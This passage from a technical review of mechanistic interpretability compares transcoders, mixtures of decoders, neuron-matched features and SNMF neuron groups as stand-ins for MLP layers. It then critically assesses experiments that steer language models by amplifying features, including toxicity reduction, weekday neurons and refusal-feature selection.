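where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Vh is the output of a complete, dense MLP layer as wide as the original, and the experts only rescale it. In the extreme case, h and V could copy the original layer and one expert could stay on at constant strength with every entry of c equal to one. The loss would be perfect and the decomposition would explain nothing. The trained MxDs did learn one expert that was active for every token they showed, though a small change to the training removed it at little cost.

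Two of Oldfield and colleagues' experiments suggest that the dense part matters a lot. On Llama-3.2-3B, giving the hidden layer the same gated form as the original made the error almost ten times smaller than with an ungated one. A version with a dense hidden layer and low-rank experts did worse than an MxD but far better than a transcoder. Full rank therefore helps, but it is not the main reason MxDs beat transcoders.

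The dense part also makes an expert harder to predict than a transcoder feature. Expert n writes cₙ ⊙ (Vh), whose direction changes with the text, so it has no fixed list of promoted tokens to check a label against.

### Steering with experts

Oldfield and colleagues tested whether the experts could steer a model. They left the original layer in place and added a multiple of one unit's contribution to its output y:

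transcoder feature: y + 100 dₙ

MxD expert: y + 100 Wₙh

For each of the first 100 units in each stand-in, the steered model wrote ten 32-token texts beginning "Let's talk about". Two other language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, then scored each set from 0 to 1 on whether the texts shared a concept or style, and on whether they were grammatical. MxDs did about as well as the other stand-ins, with a similar trade-off between the two scores, even though they were much more faithful to the original layer.

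The researchers say they ran the test to check that the units affect the output "in a predictable way", not to show that either method competes with the best ways of controlling a model. Even for that purpose, it is quite a weak test. The judges looked for any theme the ten texts had in common, rather than one predicted from the unit's label. A unit that made every text repetitive could score well on the first scale. The researchers also used a strength of 100 for every unit, but a transcoder's dₙ has a fixed length and an expert's Wₙh does not, so the interventions may have differed a lot in size.

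### Transcoder features that match neurons

Oldfield and colleagues wanted replacements that imitate the MLP layer more closely. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski asked what transcoders add to the existing neurons, after other researchers had found compact, neuron-based explanations of model behaviour. Their study covered 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

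To compare a feature with a gated neuron, they first needed a single direction that the neuron reads, and a gated neuron has two reading vectors, gᵢ and kᵢ. When the gate reading gᵢ · x is large, Swish barely changes it, so the activation is roughly the product (gᵢ · x)(kᵢ · x). A small change δ in the input then changes the activation by about

(kᵢ · x)(gᵢ · δ) + (gᵢ · x)(kᵢ · δ)

If both readings are positive and similar in size, this is proportional to (kᵢ + gᵢ) · δ. If kᵢ · x is negative, it is proportional to (kᵢ − gᵢ) · δ. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations, each with its own reading direction. The two units write in opposite directions, vᵢ and −vᵢ.

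They call a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if its encoder vector matches one of these reading directions and its decoder vector matches the vector that the same neuron writes. Two vectors match if their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, exceeds a cutoff of 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the test. In most of the transcoders, features above the cutoff form a separate cluster, so the cutoff is not arbitrary, although its best value varies.

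Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but are active more than ten times as often as other features. The table gives their share for 11 of the 13 transcoders, leaving out denser versions for two of the Gemma models. The two middle columns describe one layer, two-thirds of the way up the model, with a cutoff of 0.6. The last two columns are averages over half the layers, with a cutoff of 0.7.

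| Model | Share of dictionary, one layer | Share of activations, one layer | Share of activations, lower half | Share of activations, upper half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 8.0% | 56.1% | 39% | 51% |
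| Qwen 3 8B | 9.3% | 56.6% | 42% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% | 24% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.0% | 38.0% | 10% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 28.7% | 49.3% | 43% | 35% |

In nine of these 11 models, neuron features account for more of the activity in the upper half of the layers than in the lower half. The effect of model size is less certain. In the Gemma 3 family, neuron features' share of activations at two-thirds depth rises steadily with model size, from 58% to 83%, but their average share over the upper half goes up and down between 43% and 55%. Their share of the dictionary also rises with model size, partly because larger models have more neurons to copy but the Gemma 3 transcoders all have 262,000 features.

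A neuron feature differs slightly from the neuron it matches. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features were typically active about a third as often as their neurons. This may make them easier to label, because neurons are easiest to interpret at their strongest activations. When a language model sorted text excerpts by which of two units they activated, it did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features if the excerpts were the units' strongest examples. It did noticeably worse with neurons if the excerpts came from the units' whole range of activation.

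### Retraining and local behaviour

Shabalin and Piotrowski then asked whether the remaining features correspond to anything in the layer. To test this, they retrained the transcoder for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B from different random weights and counted the features that had a close match in both runs. With 32,000 features, 9,800 recurred, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 recurred, and just under half of those were neuron features. That total is about the same as the 20,480 units they get by splitting the layer's 10,240 neurons by sign.

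These transcoders used the TopK rule. The result looks quite different with JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features had 67,000 that recurred but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least 54,000 features recurred without matching any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these features. The Gemma 3 transcoders in the table also use JumpReLU, so it would be premature to dismiss all their features that match no neuron as accidents of training.

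Another test compares the transcoder's Jacobian with that of the MLP layer. The Jacobian J is a matrix that describes a layer's local behaviour. If the input changes by a small amount δ, the output changes by approximately Jδ. For a transcoder,

J δ = sum over active features of dᵢ (eᵢ · δ)

where eᵢ is a feature's encoder vector and dᵢ its decoder vector. This matters for control, because steering an earlier layer changes the input to every layer above it. A stand-in can give the right output for ordinary text and still respond wrongly to such a change.

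In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP layer's was only about 0.3. Even with the best rescaling, the transcoder would account for roughly 9% (0.3 squared) of the layer's response to small changes in random directions. The neuron features alone gave the same 0.3, and the other features alone gave about 0.05. In late layers, keeping an equal number of the model's own neurons matched the layer at least as well as the full transcoder. The calculation doesn't include a skip path, which could supply some of this response. It also covers only small changes, and steering often involves large ones.

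The features that match no neuron may have moved little during training. In a TopK transcoder, their encoder vectors had a median similarity of 0.48 to their random starting values, compared with about zero for features that match a neuron. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoder vectors at neuron directions instead, 92% ended up with a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% from a random start. Training seems to leave many encoder vectors near their starting values, so a match with a neuron is good evidence about the layer only if the encoder vector started from random values.

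### Reconstruction error and KL divergence

If neurons carry so much of what a transcoder learns, a few neurons might replace the layer on their own. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons at each token, typically 32 to 128 of them, and set the rest to zero. On Gemma 3 4B this worked very badly at first. The squared error was larger than if the layer had always written its average output. They then trained a single matrix M to correct the result:

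corrected output = M × (sum of aᵢvᵢ over the neurons kept) + constant

After this correction, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was lower than with transcoders, as it was in the other models tested. On Gemma 3 4B, the reconstruction error was still much higher than the transcoders'. Adding a skip path reduced this error but did not improve the KL divergence.

The two measures can disagree because squared error counts every mistake in the layer's output equally, while KL divergence counts only those that change the prediction. Suppose one stand-in is off by 3 units in a direction that later layers and the unembedding ignore, and another is off by 1 unit in a direction that separates two likely tokens. The first has nine times the squared error, but only the second changes the model's prediction. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves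 the reconstruction but is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

The comparison was not quite even, though, because they trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence and didn't give the transcoders the same extra training. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) shows how much such training can matter. It added a term to the transcoders' training loss to help their outputs fit with later layers. Without this term, the reconstruction error stayed very low but the KL divergence rose, especially when the transcoders replaced the model's last few layers.

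A fairer comparison also favours neurons, but by less. Shabalin and Piotrowski built a transcoder in which each feature belongs to a neuron and can be active only when that neuron is among the strongest. Its reconstruction error was 13% higher than that of an ordinary transcoder with the same number of active features, but its KL divergence was 11% lower.

The correction also changes what neuron *i* writes, from vᵢ in the real model to Mvᵢ in the corrected stand-in, because M multiplies every term of the sum. The matrix probably works by making the remaining neurons compensate for the removed ones. An engineer who edits the real neuron should therefore predict its direct effect from vᵢ, even though using Mvᵢ makes the stand-in more faithful.

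### Two-word phrases

Transcoder features have a clear advantage over neurons for narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security". For each phrase, they searched the first six layers for the transcoder feature and the neuron that best distinguished it from text with only one of its words. They then checked whether the passage with the strongest activation contained the phrase. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the phrases with transcoder features and for none with neurons.

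The likely reason is that there are far more phrases than neurons, and each phrase is rare. A layer with 10,240 neurons has too few to give each phrase its own, but a transcoder with 262,000 features has enough. The neurons still contain the information, since a simple classifier could detect the phrases almost perfectly using eight neurons instead of one. Gemma 4 26B, which divides each MLP layer into many experts, has about 90,000 expert neurons per layer, and single neurons matched 20.1% of the phrases. The number of units isn't the only factor. In Qwen 3 4B, a transcoder with a training objective that also rewards smaller parts of the dictionary matched 21.7%, while an ordinary one of the same size matched 2.6%.

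Transcoder features lose their advantage over single neurons on broader concepts. On 113 classification tasks that included sentiment, language and toxicity, the best single neuron matched or beat the best transcoder feature, on average, in all eight models tested.

Transcoders can also separate the meanings of a polysemantic neuron. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", one to colours in general, and one to words that sound like "red", such as "ted". A transcoder feature that responds only to "red" is mostly a blend of the first two neurons. That feature is a better starting point than any of the three neurons for removing "red" while keeping "transparent". But Shabalin and Piotrowski are not sure to what extent the model itself represents such features.

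### Why a faithful stand-in may not have separate controls

The swap test measures the sum of a stand-in's parts, and an intervention usually changes only one of them. Suppose that two features, A and B, are always active together and equally strongly. Together they write a(d_A + d_B). Now move any vector w from one to the other:

a(d_A + w) + a(d_B − w) = a(d_A + d_B)

The output is the same on every text, so the loss and the KL divergence are too. But steering with A alone now also adds w, which could be anything. A sparsity penalty would tend to merge A and B, as in the "blue square" example, and then nobody could change them separately.

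Experiments on addition show that testing parts in isolation can be misleading. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, and removing them cut accuracy from about 94% to 23.6%. In a transcoder for the same layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that write in the relevant directions. Of these, 63 closely matched the neurons and 24 did not. Removing the 63 lowered accuracy to 75.2%, while removing the 24 had no noticeable effect, and they took the 24 to be artefacts of incomplete training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%, a much larger drop than the two separate results would suggest, so the 24 evidently do matter once the others are gone.

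A stand-in can also skip a step that the model takes. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe a case where the real computation has two steps, but a transcoder whose features can write to several later layers at once reproduces the result perfectly in one. They argue that the sparsity penalty encourages this because skipping the middle step requires fewer active features. The stand-in then has no feature to change for anyone who wants to intervene on that step.

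To test whether parts are independent, researchers have to change them one at a time and measure the unintended effects as well as the intended one. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) describes a test that steers with the feature most closely associated with one concept and records how the probability of every other concept changes. The paper also cites evidence that the features that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. A researcher who chooses a feature by the texts that activate it may therefore steer with the wrong one, even if the replacement reproduces the MLP layer accurately.

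## Experiments that turn single components up

The simplest way to find out how a component affects a model's output is to raise its activation and read what the model writes. Researchers have made a model less toxic this way, and have steered others towards chosen concepts or particular days of the week. However, many of these tests are easier to pass than they look, and researchers can only partly predict which components will work.

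### Raising ten neurons to reduce toxicity

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) followed up the key-value paper with *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, which examines the vectors that MLP neurons write. They multiplied each vector by the unembedding, listed the 30 tokens it promotes most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns shared by at least four of them. One vector, for example, promotes "coffee", "tea" and "sushi". In GPT-2, about 37% of the tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same average and spread.

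Geva and colleagues also studied cases where an MLP layer changes the model's top candidate for the next token. When a token lost first place, the ten neurons that contributed most to the layer's output had, on average, barely changed that token's score. It seemed to lose because the layer promoted another token. The researchers reasoned that the best way to suppress toxic words might be to promote harmless ones.

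To test this, they spent less than five minutes searching the lists for vectors that promote words such as "safe" and "thank". They picked ten and fixed the matching activations at 3, a fairly high value. GPT-2 then continued 1,225 prompts known to make language models produce extremely toxic text. Perspective, an automatic service that grades text for toxicity, scored each 20-token continuation.

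| Method | Toxic continuations | Threats | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 58.5% | 16.4% | 21.7 |
| Ten neurons chosen by hand | 30.8% | 6.0% | 25.3 |
| Ten neurons chosen automatically | 52.7% | 13.3% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 7.8% | 23.9 |
| List of banned words | 46.9% | 16.3% | not reported |

Lower perplexity means better prediction. Self-debiasing, an earlier method, prompts the model with an added phrase that encourages toxicity, measures which words become more likely, and then makes those words less likely in the real output.

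The hand-picked neurons reduced toxicity the most, but they also raised perplexity the most, by 17% compared with 10% for self-debiasing. A fairer test would tune both methods to the same perplexity. The automatic method picked vectors whose top tokens Perspective graded as non-toxic, but toxicity fell by only a tenth, even though Perspective also scored the results. So raising any ten harmless vectors isn't enough, and the specific words they promote seem to matter. Geva and colleagues did not report a test with ten random neurons, which would have shown how much of the fall comes from disturbing the model at all. Perplexity was also their only measure of side effects, and it would not show whether the model had started thanking people in inappropriate contexts. They advise against using the method in real applications without further work.

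### Features of a one-layer model

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues did similar experiments with SAE features in place of neurons. They used a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons. Anthropic's own summary, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, describes more than 4,000 features for this layer, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human evaluator who didn't know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret. The researchers then artificially activated features while the model wrote (often called pinning or clamping), and the output changed as the features' labels suggested. The summary doesn't include a success rate, so this is evidence that pinning can work, but weaker evidence that it usually does.

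The effect of an intervention is also easiest to predict in a one-layer model, because the MLP output goes straight to the final normalisation and the unembedding, and no later layer can respond to the change. Apart from normalisation, the direct effect on the next token is therefore the whole effect. If a feature's vector promotes Hebrew letters, pinning the feature will make those letters more likely. The Hebrew text the model generates then becomes part of its input, which may reinforce the change.

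### Finding groups of neurons by factorisation

Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF), which Shafran and colleagues applied to MLP layers, builds each feature from a small group of the model's own neurons, whereas an SAE learns its directions from scratch.

The method starts by running the model on a set of texts and recording every neuron's activation at every token. These numbers form a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token. SNMF then looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to A:

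A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, which lists how strongly each neuron takes part. Each column of Y contains one token's coefficients, which measure how much of each feature that token uses. The coefficients can't be negative, so a token can only add features together. The method is called "semi" nonnegative because the entries of Z can be negative, since neurons in modern models can have negative activations.

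For example, take a layer with three neurons and two features, z₁ = (2, 1, 0) and z₂ = (0, 1, −3). A token with coefficients 1 and 0.5 has activations of

1 × (2, 1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1, −3) = (2, 1.5, −1.5)

The second neuron belongs to both groups, which is how the method represents a polysemantic neuron.

The algorithm begins with random matrices and improves them in turn. With Y held fixed, the best Z has an exact formula, much like the one for fitting a line to data:

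Z ← AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Here λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. With Z held fixed, the algorithm multiplies each entry of Y by a correction factor:

Y ← Y ⊙ √( ([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y) )

The subscripts + and − denote the absolute values of a matrix's positive and negative entries. The factor is above one when a larger coefficient would reduce the error and below one when a smaller coefficient would. The factor is never negative, so the coefficients aren't either. To keep the groups small, the algorithm also sets all but the largest 1% of entries in each column of Z to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, this leaves about 143 of the 14,336 neurons in each group.

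Finally, each group needs a vector that it writes to the residual stream. This is the sum of what its neurons write, weighted by their entries in Z:

fᵢ = zᵢ₁v₁ + zᵢ₂v₂ + … + zᵢₙvₙ

In the example, f₁ is 2v₁ + v₂. Steering with a group means adding a multiple of fᵢ. Because the layer's output is linear in its activations, this is the same as raising the activations of all the neurons in the group together.

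SNMF also makes features easy to label, because each row of Y shows which tokens activate a feature and how strongly. But the experiments were small. The main ones used 200 sentences about 20 concepts and looked for 100 features per layer. Shafran and colleagues tried at most 400 features per layer, and don't know whether the method scales to thousands.

### The steering test

Shafran and colleagues gave each model the prompt "I think that" and steered with one feature at a time. They set the strength to reach each of seven target values of KL divergence, and tried both fᵢ and −fᵢ in case a feature suppressed its concept. They generated eight texts for each of the 14 combinations of strength and sign, or 112 texts per feature. GPT-4o-mini scored the texts from 0 to 2 on both fluency and how well they expressed the feature's label. The researchers kept the best result among the 14 combinations.

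The experiments compared SNMF with three alternatives. The first was SAEs with 100 features, trained on the same neuron activations. The second was a random sample of 100 features from large public SAEs, trained on the layers' outputs. The third was difference-in-means, computed from 72 sentences that express each concept and 72 neutral ones.

Shafran and colleagues found that SNMF features steered better than SAE features in every layer they tested of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and matched or beat difference-in-means in many layers. They suggest that difference-in-means picks up unrelated concepts that happen to occur in the positive sentences, especially in early layers, where the model has done little to combine words in context. Steering in early layers often produced the intended concept but damaged fluency, because every later layer processed the altered vector.

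The small SAEs were a weak baseline. They had so little training data and so few features that training was unstable, and stronger sparsity penalties left many features that never activated. The researchers trained 252 of them to find usable ones, and think more tuning could make such SAEs competitive. The public SAEs are a better comparison, though a random sample of their features includes many that nobody would choose for steering.

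### Labels that come from the output

Shafran and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write the labels that a judge later scores texts against. For early layers, it based them on the texts that activate each feature. For later layers, it based them on the tokens that the feature's vector promotes and suppresses most, because earlier research had found that such labels describe late features better.

This makes the test partly circular in later layers. Suppose a feature's vector promotes "violin", "cello" and "orchestra", so its label is "classical music". The experimenter adds the vector in increasing amounts, and the judge checks whether the text is about classical music. The direct-effect formula already predicts that those tokens will become more likely relative to most others, and few layers remain that could interfere. A high score shows that the promoted tokens have a common theme and that the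 model can write fluent text while being pushed towards them. But it doesn't show that this group of neurons has anything to do with classical music when the model runs normally. Someone could build a vector that passes the same test by adding up the unembedding rows for musical words, without looking at any neurons.

All the methods, including difference-in-means, got their late-layer labels this way. This treats the methods equally, but it hides the main advantage of difference-in-means: the experimenter chooses the concept first. A developer who wants a model to write about classical music needs a vector for that concept, so a vector that reliably produces an effect they didn't choose is less useful. The early-layer results are better evidence on this point because their labels come from the input, while the test is on the output.

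Keeping only the best of 14 settings also inflates the scores. If the settings were independent and each had a 10% chance of scoring well by luck, at least one would do so 77% of the time. Real settings are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but a method with more variable results still gains more from this rule. Counting both signs also weakens the prediction, because a feature can succeed when the experimenter turns it down. A common remedy for the inflated scores is to choose the setting on some prompts and score it on others. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this for the steering tests in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, choosing the strength on five instructions and scoring it on another five.

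### The weekday neurons

Another experiment by Shafran and colleagues avoids most of these problems. They applied SNMF to sentences about days, months and other units of time, and found a feature for each day of the week. The labels came from the texts that activate the features. They compared the strongest neurons in each feature. All seven days shared a core of neurons, and each day had some of its own. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the other five days.

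If the core represents the general idea of a day, raising it should promote all seven day names. Raising the neurons that belong only to Thursday should promote "Thursday". The researchers tested both predictions in GPT-2 Large, again with the prompt "I think that". Each column of the table is a group of raised neurons, and each row gives the change in one day's logit.

| Day's logit | Shared core | Mon only | Tue only | Wed only | Thu only | Fri only | Sat only | Sun only |
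|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Monday" | +5.8 | **+2.0** | −3.3 | −2.7 | −0.9 | −2.9 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| "Tuesday" | +5.7 | −0.8 | **+0.5** | −3.2 | −1.0 | −2.8 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| "Wednesday" | +5.4 | −1.0 | −2.2 | **+2.5** | +0.6 | −2.7 | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| "Thursday" | +5.8 | −1.2 | −2.4 | −2.7 | **+4.5** | −1.6 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| "Friday" | +6.0 | −0.8 | −2.4 | −4.3 | −0.1 | **+1.3** | −0.5 | −0.8 |
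| "Saturday" | +5.4 | −1.1 | −3.2 | −3.2 | −1.7 | −1.9 | **+2.4** | −0.8 |
| "Sunday" | +4.7 | −0.1 | −2.8 | −2.7 | −0.5 | −2.6 | +0.7 | **+2.6** |

Both predictions held. The core raised all seven days by a similar amount, and each day's own neurons raised that day. Each day's neurons also lowered the other days in 40 of 42 cases. In the two exceptions, Thursday's neurons slightly raised "Wednesday" and Saturday's slightly raised "Sunday".

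Thursday's neurons mostly promote "Thursday", while Tuesday's barely promote "Tuesday" but lower the logits of the other days by 2.2 to 3.3. This raises "Tuesday" by 3.8 logits relative to "Monday", which multiplies the odds of Tuesday over Monday by about 45. The neurons that belong only to Tuesday therefore seem to affect which day the model names, and would do little to make it name a day at all.

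If the effects added up, raising the core and Tuesday's neurons together would raise "Tuesday" by 6.2, "Friday" by 3.6 and "Monday" by 2.5. Later layers might respond differently to the two changes at once, however. Shafran and colleagues did not report this combination, but it would be a good test because the table gives exact values to compare against.

The shared core also complicates removing a concept. Ablating every neuron in the Saturday feature would damage the model's handling of the other six days, but ablating only Saturday's own neurons would leave most of the general idea of a day in place.

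The table is limited evidence of precise control. It covers only seven of about 50,000 tokens, so it doesn't show whether the core also promotes months or dates. It also doesn't give probabilities, and a token's logit can rise while its probability stays the same or falls, as in the three-token example earlier. Tuesday's logit rose by 0.5, but its probability could easily have stayed the same or fallen if many other tokens' logits rose by more.

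### Output scores

An engineer steering a model towards a concept may have thousands of features to choose from, and testing them all is slow. Engineers usually pick a feature whose activating texts match the concept, but the features that detect a concept are often not the ones that make the model produce it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) therefore looked for a better way to choose features in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*.

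They gave each feature two scores. Both use the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder vector promotes most, here called its top tokens. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that also appear among its top tokens. The output score comes from a small trial. The researchers give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and amplify the feature strongly. They find the feature's top token that now ranks highest in the model's prediction, and compute

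P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it. The rank makes little difference in practice, because with a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, even a token ranked 1,000th loses only 0.4% of its score. The output score is therefore roughly the probability that the model's next word is one the feature promotes.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third it was the other way round, and few features scored high on both. One feature in layer 8, which activates on the word "primary", has an input score of 0.82. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22, which promotes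 "hair", has an input score of zero but an output score of 0.81. When they amplified it by a suitable amount, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

They then steered with the features and counted how many top tokens appeared in each text of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 over all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Random sets of the same number of features showed no gain. Part of the gain comes from selecting later layers, but selecting by score also raised the average within those layers, from about 0.8.

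This measure counts the same tokens that the output score is based on, and the output score is itself a shorter steering trial, so the two are bound to agree to some extent. The steering benchmark AxBench provides a more convincing, independent check, in which a judge scores texts from 0 to 2 against the benchmark's own concepts. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. These averages are 1.9 and 1.2 times as high as in the unfiltered run. Arad and colleagues describe improvements of two to three times, but they compare with the benchmark's published scores for SAEs.

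Filtering also changes which concepts are in the average, because a concept drops out if its feature has a low output score. An engineer who wanted to steer towards that concept still has no way to do so. The score is useful for identifying features that will not work, but it doesn't help find better ones.

All these features came from SAEs trained on the residual stream, which sums the outputs of all earlier layers, so they don't show which MLP layer, if any, is responsible for a concept. Arad and colleagues list this as a limitation. In principle, the output score should also work for neurons, transcoder features and SNMF groups, because it needs only a vector to add to the residual stream and each of these has one, but Arad and colleagues did not test this.

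### Forecasts from the geometry of features

An output score still requires running the altered model. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how hard a feature would be to steer with, using only the SAE's weights. They measured how close a feature's decoder vector is to others in the dictionary, mainly through neighbour density, which is the vector's average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours.

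They studied refusal and, like Arad and colleagues, used features from the residual stream. They chose features that were more active on harmful requests than on neutral text and that changed the model's output when amplified. For each one, they steered at eight strengths from 0.25 to 20 and recorded the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by ten percentage points. They then calculated the rank correlation between that strength and neighbour density. A negative correlation means that features in crowded regions raise refusal at lower strengths.

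| Model and layer | Depth | Features that never reached the threshold | Correlation, all features | Correlation, without those features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 77% | 12% | −0.206 | −0.288 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20, larger SAE | 77% | 11% | −0.394 | −0.435 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 85% | 27% | −0.222 | −0.512 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 92% | not reported | −0.149 | −0.125 |
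| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 48% | 3% | −0.523 | −0.546 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 86% | 46% | −0.258 | −0.327 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 47% | 0% | −0.188 | −0.188 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 72% | 0% | −0.220 | −0.220 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 50% | 13% | +0.275 | about 0 |

The second-to-last column is closer to an engineer's situation than the last column, which Khan and colleagues emphasise, because nobody knows in advance which features will fail. The forecasts in that column are mostly weak, and the best is for Gemma-2-9B at layer 20. In Qwen3-8B the sign is reversed, because the features that never worked tended to be in crowded regions, so an engineer who applied the rule learned on Gemma would choose worse than chance.

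The geometric measures also could not predict the required strength itself, as the researchers' regression explained almost none of the variation. They were better at ranking features. Given one feature that needed a strength of 3 or less and a harder one, they would rank the pair correctly between 61% and 82% of the time, depending on the model and layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

The failure at layer 24 may be partly an artefact. Khan and colleagues scaled each strength by the typical size of the residual stream, which is about 2.5 times larger at layer 24 than at layer 22. The same settings therefore steered the model much more strongly, and its text became incoherent. They also measured refusal crudely, by matching set phrases such as "I cannot", which caught only 57.5% of the refusals that an independent judge found. They argue that such errors make the relationship look weaker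 than it is, which is plausible if the errors are unrelated to the geometry.

The proposed explanation for the pattern is that steering a feature with many neighbours also pushes along their directions, so a smaller push is enough if the neighbours promote refusal too. For example, if two decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.4, adding 10 units of one also adds 4 units along the other. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easy features were about 3.4 times more aligned with an average refusal direction than the neighbours of hard ones.

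If this is right, the features that are easiest to steer with may also be the least precise, because they work by activating neighbouring features, some of which may have effects the engineer doesn't want. Khan and colleagues recognise this risk but left side effects for later research, so it isn't known whether an engineer should look for crowded features or avoid them.

### Whether interpretable features steer better

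Researchers are interested in SAEs largely because they hope that features people can understand will also be good for steering models. Wang and colleagues tested this by training 90 SAEs on the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B. The SAEs covered five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to 820 active features per token.

To score interpretability, a language model read 15 short passages with a feature's activations marked and wrote a description of the feature. It then used the description to guess which of 14 new passages would activate the feature. The steering score follows AxBench's method. A judge rates each text from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept, how relevant it is to the instruction and how fluent it is. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. Each SAE's scores are averages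 over 100 features.

The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's τ) was 0.298, so if we pick two of the SAEs at random, the more interpretable one also steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and there was no clear link in those with 520 or more active features. These results can help someone choose between SAEs, but they don't show whether clearly labeled features steer better than vaguely labeled ones within the same SAE.

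Average steering scores were only 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2, so a typical feature hardly worked. Wang and colleagues looked for exceptions by measuring how much each feature changed the model's confidence. They amplified the feature on the prompt "From my experience," and recorded the change in −log p, where p is the probability of the model's top token. For example, if p rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the change is −1.5. They selected the features with the largest changes in either direction.

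| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

This works surprisingly well, given that the measure doesn't take meaning into account. It would also select a feature that makes the model certain of a useless word. Part of the advantage may come from the procedure. The researchers tried several subsets of features for each SAE, some with only a handful, and kept the one that steered best. They then used a subset of the same size for the output score, though a different size might have suited it better. They report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but the averages in the table imply gains of 41%, 37% and 13%. Even the best scores are far below the maximum of 2.

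Wang and colleagues also conclude that the link between interpretability and steering disappears among the most effective features, where they found a correlation of −0.069. But they correlated interpretability with each SAE's percentage improvement after selection, not its final steering score. An SAE that already steers fairly well has less room for a large percentage gain. Since the more interpretable SAEs tended to start higher, the correlation could be near zero even if they also finished higher. The result suggests only that interpretability doesn't predict how much selection will help.

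### Detecting a concept and producing it

Engineers often steer with many features at once, choosing those that rank highest by how differently they activate on texts with and without the desired behaviour. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found that beyond the top few features, this ranking poorly predicts how well a feature steers. They took the 100 highest-ranked features for a task and replaced the lower half with random picks from ranks 50 to 150. In 32 attempts, some of these partly random sets steered better than the original set. Liu et al. suggest that feature splitting is one cause, because some of the split features rank low but steer well.

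Liu and colleagues' remedy is to add features whose vectors are similar to those of the top-ranked ones. This improved the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking method that they tried, by a median of about 1.2 percentage points and at most 4.5. The small but consistent benefit of adding these neighbours fits Khan and colleagues' explanation of why crowded features are easier to steer with.

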